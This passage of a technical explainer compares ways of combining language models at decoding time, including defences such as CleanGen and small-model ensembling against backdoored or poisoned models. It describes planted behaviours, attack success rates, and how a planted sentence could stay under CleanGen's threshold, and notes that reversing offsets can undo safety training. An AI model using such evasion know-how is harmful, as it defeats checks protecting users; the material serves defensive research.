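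Two of the three models prefer "awful", so none of the symmetric rules clearly favors "good", whereas the correct roles easily do. The minimum gives "awful" a probability of 0.33. Correct roles lower that by 0.20, but swapping the expert with the anti-expert raises it by 0.52. Someone who wanted to avoid "awful", and was unsure only which of the two review models was which, would need to be about 73% sure before the roles did better on average than the minimum.

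Combining models by role can also give a token a higher probability than any individual model does, as it does for "good". The most extreme case is the stray fragment from the first version of this example. No model gives it a probability above 0.001, but without truncation the formula gives it about 0.45.

Taking the minimum can also give a token a higher probability than any individual model does, but only through rescaling. It gives "fine" 0.33, slightly above the expert's 0.30. The lowest probabilities for the three tokens add up to 0.60, so rescaling gives each token 1.67 times the lowest probability any model gives it. Rescaling also hides how much the models disagreed. If the three tokens were complete answers, consensus sampling with s = 1 and a single round would return each one 20% of the time and nothing the other 40%.

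When the expert and anti-expert are the two teachers, the base-relative minimum returns the base distribution, because they never change a token's probability in the same direction. With exactly two teachers, the rule takes the median of the three models' probabilities, so it doesn't matter which model is called the base. With three or more teachers it does matter, and the base model serves as the trusted fallback.

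The same sensitivity to labels makes role-based methods easy to misuse. Reversing an offset can undo safety training, and Dekoninck and colleagues warn that such arithmetic could increase toxic output and perhaps bypass built-in safety filters.

### Why averaging dilutes a change but cannot veto it

The arithmetic and geometric means don't protect against a single bad model, even though they treat the models alike. This has a short proof, adapted from one by Narang and colleagues.

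Suppose model B gives a token probability p, and training on bad data has raised it in model A to (1 + δ)p. The arithmetic mean is

[p + (1 + δ)p] / 2 = (1 + δ/2)p,

which keeps exactly half the increase. The geometric mean is

√[p × (1 + δ)p] / Z = √(1 + δ) × p / Z,

where Z is the sum of √[A(v) × B(v)] over all tokens. The geometric mean of two numbers is never larger than their average, and the averages sum to 1, so Z is at most 1. The result is therefore at least √(1 + δ) × p, which is always above p. For small increases, √(1 + δ) is about 1 + δ/2, so before rescaling the geometric mean also keeps about half.

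The minimum behaves differently. Its score before rescaling is p, however large δ is, so the unchanged model has a veto over the increase.

This also matters for training. A developer might try to protect a new model by training it on every source's data while penalising its divergence from each source's teacher. Narang and colleagues show that, taken alone, this penalty is lowest at the geometric mean if it measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the new model to the teachers, and at the arithmetic mean if it measures the divergence from the teachers to the new model. In both cases, the new model can keep part of a fault that only one teacher has.

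The means and the minimum belong to one family, the generalised means, which Chan and colleagues use to organise methods for combining models. With weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to one, the combined probability is proportional to

(w₁p₁^τ + w₂p₂^τ + …)^(1/τ).

τ determines how the rule handles disagreement. The rule is the arithmetic mean when τ is 1 and approaches the geometric mean as τ approaches 0. It approaches the minimum for very large negative values of τ and the maximum for very large positive ones. Each value of τ gives the best compromise between the models under a different measure of divergence.

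To see the difference, suppose model A gives an unwanted token 0.5 and model B gives it 0.001, while the proportions among the other tokens are the same in both. With equal weights, the combined probabilities are:

| Rule | τ | Unwanted token |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | +∞ | 0.334 |
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 0.251 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.031 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.0030 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0.0020 |

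The geometric mean removes most of the increase, but the token is still 31 times as probable as under the clean model. Even the minimum makes it about twice as probable, because the models' distributions overlap by only about half, and rescaling the minimum to sum to one roughly doubles every probability.

If one model gives a token zero probability, every rule with τ at or below 0 also gives it zero, whereas rules with a positive τ can still allow it. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so in practice the strength of this veto depends on how far below zero τ is. DExperts is not a generalised mean because its anti-expert has a negative weight. A token's score falls when the anti-expert gives it a higher probability, whereas in a generalised mean, a higher probability from any model can only raise the score before rescaling.

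Averaging also limits accuracy. An average over whole answers is only as accurate as a random choice between the models, so it can never beat the best one. For example, averaging models that are right 80% and 60% of the time gives 70% accuracy. A product of the models' probabilities can be more accurate than any of them. Suppose two models each give the right answer a probability of 0.6 and give the remaining 0.4 to different wrong answers. The product puts all the probability on the right answer, since that is the only one they share. But if both give 0.6 to the same wrong answer and 0.4 to the right one, the product raises the wrong answer's probability to 0.69.

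Chan and colleagues tested four members of the family on pairs of prompts and pairs of models, using Llama, Qwen and Phi models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The minimum did best overall. Combinations usually beat the better of their two prompts or models at tasks such as writing database queries and sorting words, but not on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. They suggest that combining helps most when both models do moderately well on the same problems, since there is little to gain when one already succeeds or both fail.

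### One trusted model and one suspect

Between full knowledge and none is a common situation in which a developer has a capable model of doubtful origin and a weaker one that seems clean. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, use the weaker model, called the reference, to check the other for backdoors. For each token that the suspect model picks, the program computes

suspicion = suspect model's probability / reference model's probability.

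If the ratio is 20 or more, CleanGen discards the token and uses one from the reference model instead. Contrastive decoding favors tokens with a high ratio, but CleanGen treats a high ratio as a warning because its roles rest on different knowledge. Contrastive decoding assumes that what only the stronger model has learned is valuable, whereas CleanGen allows for the possibility that it may have been planted.

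To save time, the suspect model generates four tokens before the reference model checks them all at once. Longer blocks waste more work when an early token fails. Blocks of four were the fastest on average, taking 1.30 times as long as the suspect model alone, compared with 1.85 times when checking every token separately and 1.93 times with blocks of twenty.

Li, Xu and colleagues tested five published attacks on 7-billion-parameter models. The table shows the share of responses that contained what the attacker wanted. Fine-pruning, one of the other defences, deletes some of the model's parameters and then retrains it on clean data.

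| Planted behaviour | No defence | Fine-tuning on clean data | Fine-pruning | CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted opinions | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Inserted line of code | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Favouring a brand | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful replies, multi-turn chat | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Harmful replies, single turn | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Fine-pruning came close to matching CleanGen in some cases, but it badly damaged the models. It lowered the multi-turn chat model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, from 6.31 to 4.70, whereas CleanGen left it at 6.30. CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens on ordinary prompts. The main comparison doesn't include the reference model on its own, so it doesn't show how much a user gains by keeping the suspect model.

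The reference model doesn't have to be perfectly clean. When Li, Xu and colleagues used references with backdoors from other attackers, the attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time. Like the agreement-based methods, this method needs the two models to have different faults, and it fails if the same attacker compromised both.

A threshold of 20 also means the program can never flag a token to which the reference gives more than 5%, because probabilities can't exceed 1. A strange phrase in the middle of a normal answer will stand out, but a wrong answer that looks normal may not. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) found that CleanGen reduced the attack's success from 100% to 0 when the planted output was a fixed phrase unrelated to the task. The attack still succeeded about 70% of the time when the planted output was the wrong label in a classification task.

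The reference model in that study was trained to sort news articles rather than to do the tasks in the test, and accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by 9 to 28 percentage points in the fixed-phrase experiments. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) gave CleanGen a clean reference trained for the task being tested. Three attacks that had succeeded 90% to almost 100% of the time then failed completely, and the quality of ordinary answers hardly changed. A suitable reference evidently matters a great deal, but a developer who has one already has a clean model for the task.

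*DualSentinel* (2026) used CleanGen to detect attacks and found far too many false alarms. With a 7-billion-parameter reference for Llama 2 13B, CleanGen flagged every attack and every harmless prompt. The paper's explanation is that a strong model is often certain where a weak one is not, so a high ratio can reflect either superior knowledge or tampering. The number of tokens checked may also have contributed. If CleanGen replaces 3% of tokens in ordinary text, about 95% of harmless 100-token answers will contain at least one replacement. That does little harm when the aim is to repair the text, but it makes a single replacement useless as a sign of an attack.

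Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Purifying Large Language Models by Ensembling a Small Language Model*, blend the two models at every token instead of switching between them:

combined logits = α × large suspect model + (1 − α) × small clean model.

Here α is the large model's weight, and the result is a weighted geometric mean. The idea comes from CP-Δ. If the bad examples are only in the large model's training data, the small model can serve as the one not trained on them. To test this, Li, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on 300 questions and phrases with insulting answers, and used the ordinary Llama 2 7B as the clean model. The first column of results shows how much of the planted answers the output reproduced. LAMBADA is again the last-word test, and LogiQA tests logical reasoning.

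| Weight of the large model | Planted text reproduced | LAMBADA | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 62.9 | 76.3% | 40.3% |
| 0.8 | 59.1 | 77.0% | 38.9% |
| 0.6 | 43.5 | 77.1% | 36.3% |
| 0.4 | 9.9 | 76.8% | 35.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 76.2% | 30.7% |
| 0.0 | 0.3 | 74.9% | 27.0% |

A weight of 0.4 removed 84% of the planted text and kept about 60% of the large model's advantage in logic. At 0.6, more than two thirds of the planted text remained, as expected without a veto.

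The sudden drop between 0.6 and 0.4 follows from the formula. Suppose the large model prefers a planted token to a normal one by 1,000 to 1, and the small model prefers the normal one by the same ratio. With a weight of 0.6 on the large model, the combination prefers the planted token by about 4 to 1. At 0.4, it prefers the normal one by about 4 to 1. The chance of reproducing eight such planted tokens in a row therefore falls from about 17% to a few in a million. The safe weight depends on how strongly each model prefers its own token, and developers can't measure that if they don't know what was planted.

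The method worked less well against leaks of personal data. Li, Liu and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on made-up names, addresses and passwords, and paired it with a clean model of only 160 million parameters. With a weight of 0.4, the pair leaked about a third fewer different items. With a weight of 0.2, it leaked 85% fewer, but LAMBADA accuracy fell from 62.4% to 44.4%, close to the small model's 37.9%.

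In another experiment, the large model wrote the first two tokens of each answer and the small model wrote the rest. This removed nearly all the planted text, and test scores stayed as high as the large model's. However, tests like LAMBADA depend mostly on the first token or two, so they don't measure how much worse the small model's continuation was.

### Changing the weight at each token

A fixed weight interferes everywhere in order to prevent copying in a few places. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, use the same weighted geometric mean but choose the weight separately for each token. They call the trusted model safe and the other risky, and their aim is to prevent copying from copyrighted books. The user sets a budget for how far the output may diverge from the safe model, and the program spends it as follows:

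1. It looks through the prompt for tokens that the risky model rates much more probable than the safe model does. These suggest that the risky model has memorised the passage. The average of the five largest log-ratios comes off the budget.
2. At each token, it adds a fixed allowance to whatever earlier tokens left unspent.
3. It finds the distribution closest to the risky model's whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the safe model's is within the amount available. If the two models nearly agree, this is simply the risky model's distribution. Otherwise it is a weighted geometric mean, with just enough weight on the safe model.
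4. It draws a token and deducts the divergence it used.

The divergence between two distributions over whole texts equals the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over texts. Limits on the divergence at each token therefore add up to a limit for the whole text, which most token-by-token methods lack.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it limits an average. Suppose the safe model gives each token of a 200-token passage a probability of 5%. With an allowance of 1 per token, measured with natural logarithms, the combination could still reproduce the passage about a third of the time. An allowance of 0.1 lowers this to about 3.5%. He, Hayase and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 20, and at 20 the limit would rule out very little.

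The experimental results are more convincing. The risky model was Llama 3.1 70B, and the safe one was TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained on openly licensed text. The table compares methods at settings that close at least 75% of the gap in copying between the two models, measured on 16 novels. Factuality is the share of claims supported by web searches in generated biographies, and another language model rated fluency out of 5.

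| | Factuality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| TinyComma alone | 0.09 | 3.00 |
| CP-Fuse | 0.20 | 3.21 |
| TokenSwap | 0.44 | 3.77 |
| Anchored decoding | 0.53 | 4.02 |

TokenSwap takes the probabilities of common words such as "the" from the small model and those of all other words from the large one. CP-Fuse was at a disadvantage because it is designed for two equally good models trained on separate halves of the data. Anchored decoding took only about 1.1 times as long as Llama alone because TinyComma is so small. It beats the safe model by a very large margin, so it gains more for its extra computation than many of the role-based combinations that barely beat their small expert.

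Sometimes the trusted reference is a prompt. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) protects models that write code for designing computer chips. As Narang and colleagues describe it, the program runs one model on the full request and on a version that contains only the functional requirements, where a trigger hidden in remarks about style would be missing. It then computes

stripped logits + w × (full logits − stripped logits).

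This resembles DExperts without a separate base model, except that w is at most 1 and shrinks as the two distributions diverge. Greater disagreement therefore moves the output back toward the trusted prompt, whereas in DExperts greater disagreement between the expert and the anti-expert moves the output further from the base model.

### Combining tokens and combining whole texts

Nearly all these methods combine the models one token at a time, although the reasons for trusting them often concern whole texts. In the GPT-2 experiment on physicists and authors, combining the models token by token and scoring whole texts gave very different results, and only the whole-text scores matched the intended target. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) calls the whole-text result the global product of experts and the token-by-token result the local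 product of experts. For the global product, the program rescales the probabilities once over all complete texts, while for the local product it rescales them at every token.

In an invented example, one model names physicists and the other names authors. Each starts with "a" or "Carl" with equal probability, and always follows "Carl" with "Sagan". After "a", the physics model generates "physicist" 99% of the time and "guy" 1%, while the author model generates "novelist" 99% of the time and "guy" 1%.

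| | Token by token | Whole texts |
|---|---|---|
| Carl Sagan | 50% | 99.99% |
| a guy | 50% | 0.01% |

Combining the models token by token makes both first words equally likely. After "a", the only word that both models allow is "guy", so rescaling raises its probability from 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to 1. Multiplying the whole-text probabilities instead keeps the factor of 0.0001, so "a guy" becomes very unlikely.

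In general, the token-by-token method divides the products at each step by their total, Z, and never corrects for this later. A text's probability therefore gains a factor of 1/Z wherever the models disagree. This works against the goal of finding agreement, because the largest increases go to texts that reach a point where the models put almost no probability on the same tokens.

Chan and colleagues correct this with sequential Monte Carlo, a standard statistical technique. The program writes several texts at once, ten in most of their experiments, and gives each one a weight. It extends each text using the token-by-token combination and multiplies the text's weight by the Z that rescaling would have discarded. When the weights become too uneven, it draws a new set of ten from the existing texts in proportion to their weights, so texts with high weights tend to be copied and those with low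 weights tend to be dropped. In the invented case, texts beginning with "a" would have their weights multiplied by one ten-thousandth at the second word. As the number of texts grows, the result approaches the true whole-text combination.

For the minimum and the product, closer approximations mostly went with higher accuracy. For the arithmetic mean and the maximum, the relation was weak and mostly negative. This makes sense for the mean, whose accuracy can't exceed that of its best member, however well the program approximates the mean. The improvement takes a lot of computation because every model has to process every text.

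The problem affects the methods in different ways:

- DExperts, proxy tuning and emulated fine-tuning rescale at every token, so they judge an opening by how the small models would continue it, as in the "Let's calculate" example.
- The original contrastive decoding adds up unscaled log-ratios and searches for the best total, so it doesn't receive these false bonuses. Its narrow search can still discard a good text early. The later version for reasoning, when used with sampling, does rescale.
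- CP-Δ leaked memorised text when applied token by token. The token-wise minimum has no correction comparable to the one in CP-Fuse.
- CleanGen checks each token separately. A planted sentence of eight tokens could have a ratio of 19 at every one and pass, although the suspect model would then rate the whole sentence about 17 billion times as probable as the reference does.
- Consensus sampling compares complete responses, so it avoids the problem at the price of abstaining more often.

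Sequential Monte Carlo could in principle also help role-based methods, because Chan and colleagues' definition allows any formula whose total over all texts is finite. They tested sequential Monte Carlo only on rules that treat the models alike. Applying it to DExperts or proxy tuning would show how much of those methods' weakness comes from combining models token by token and how much comes from the models chosen for the roles.
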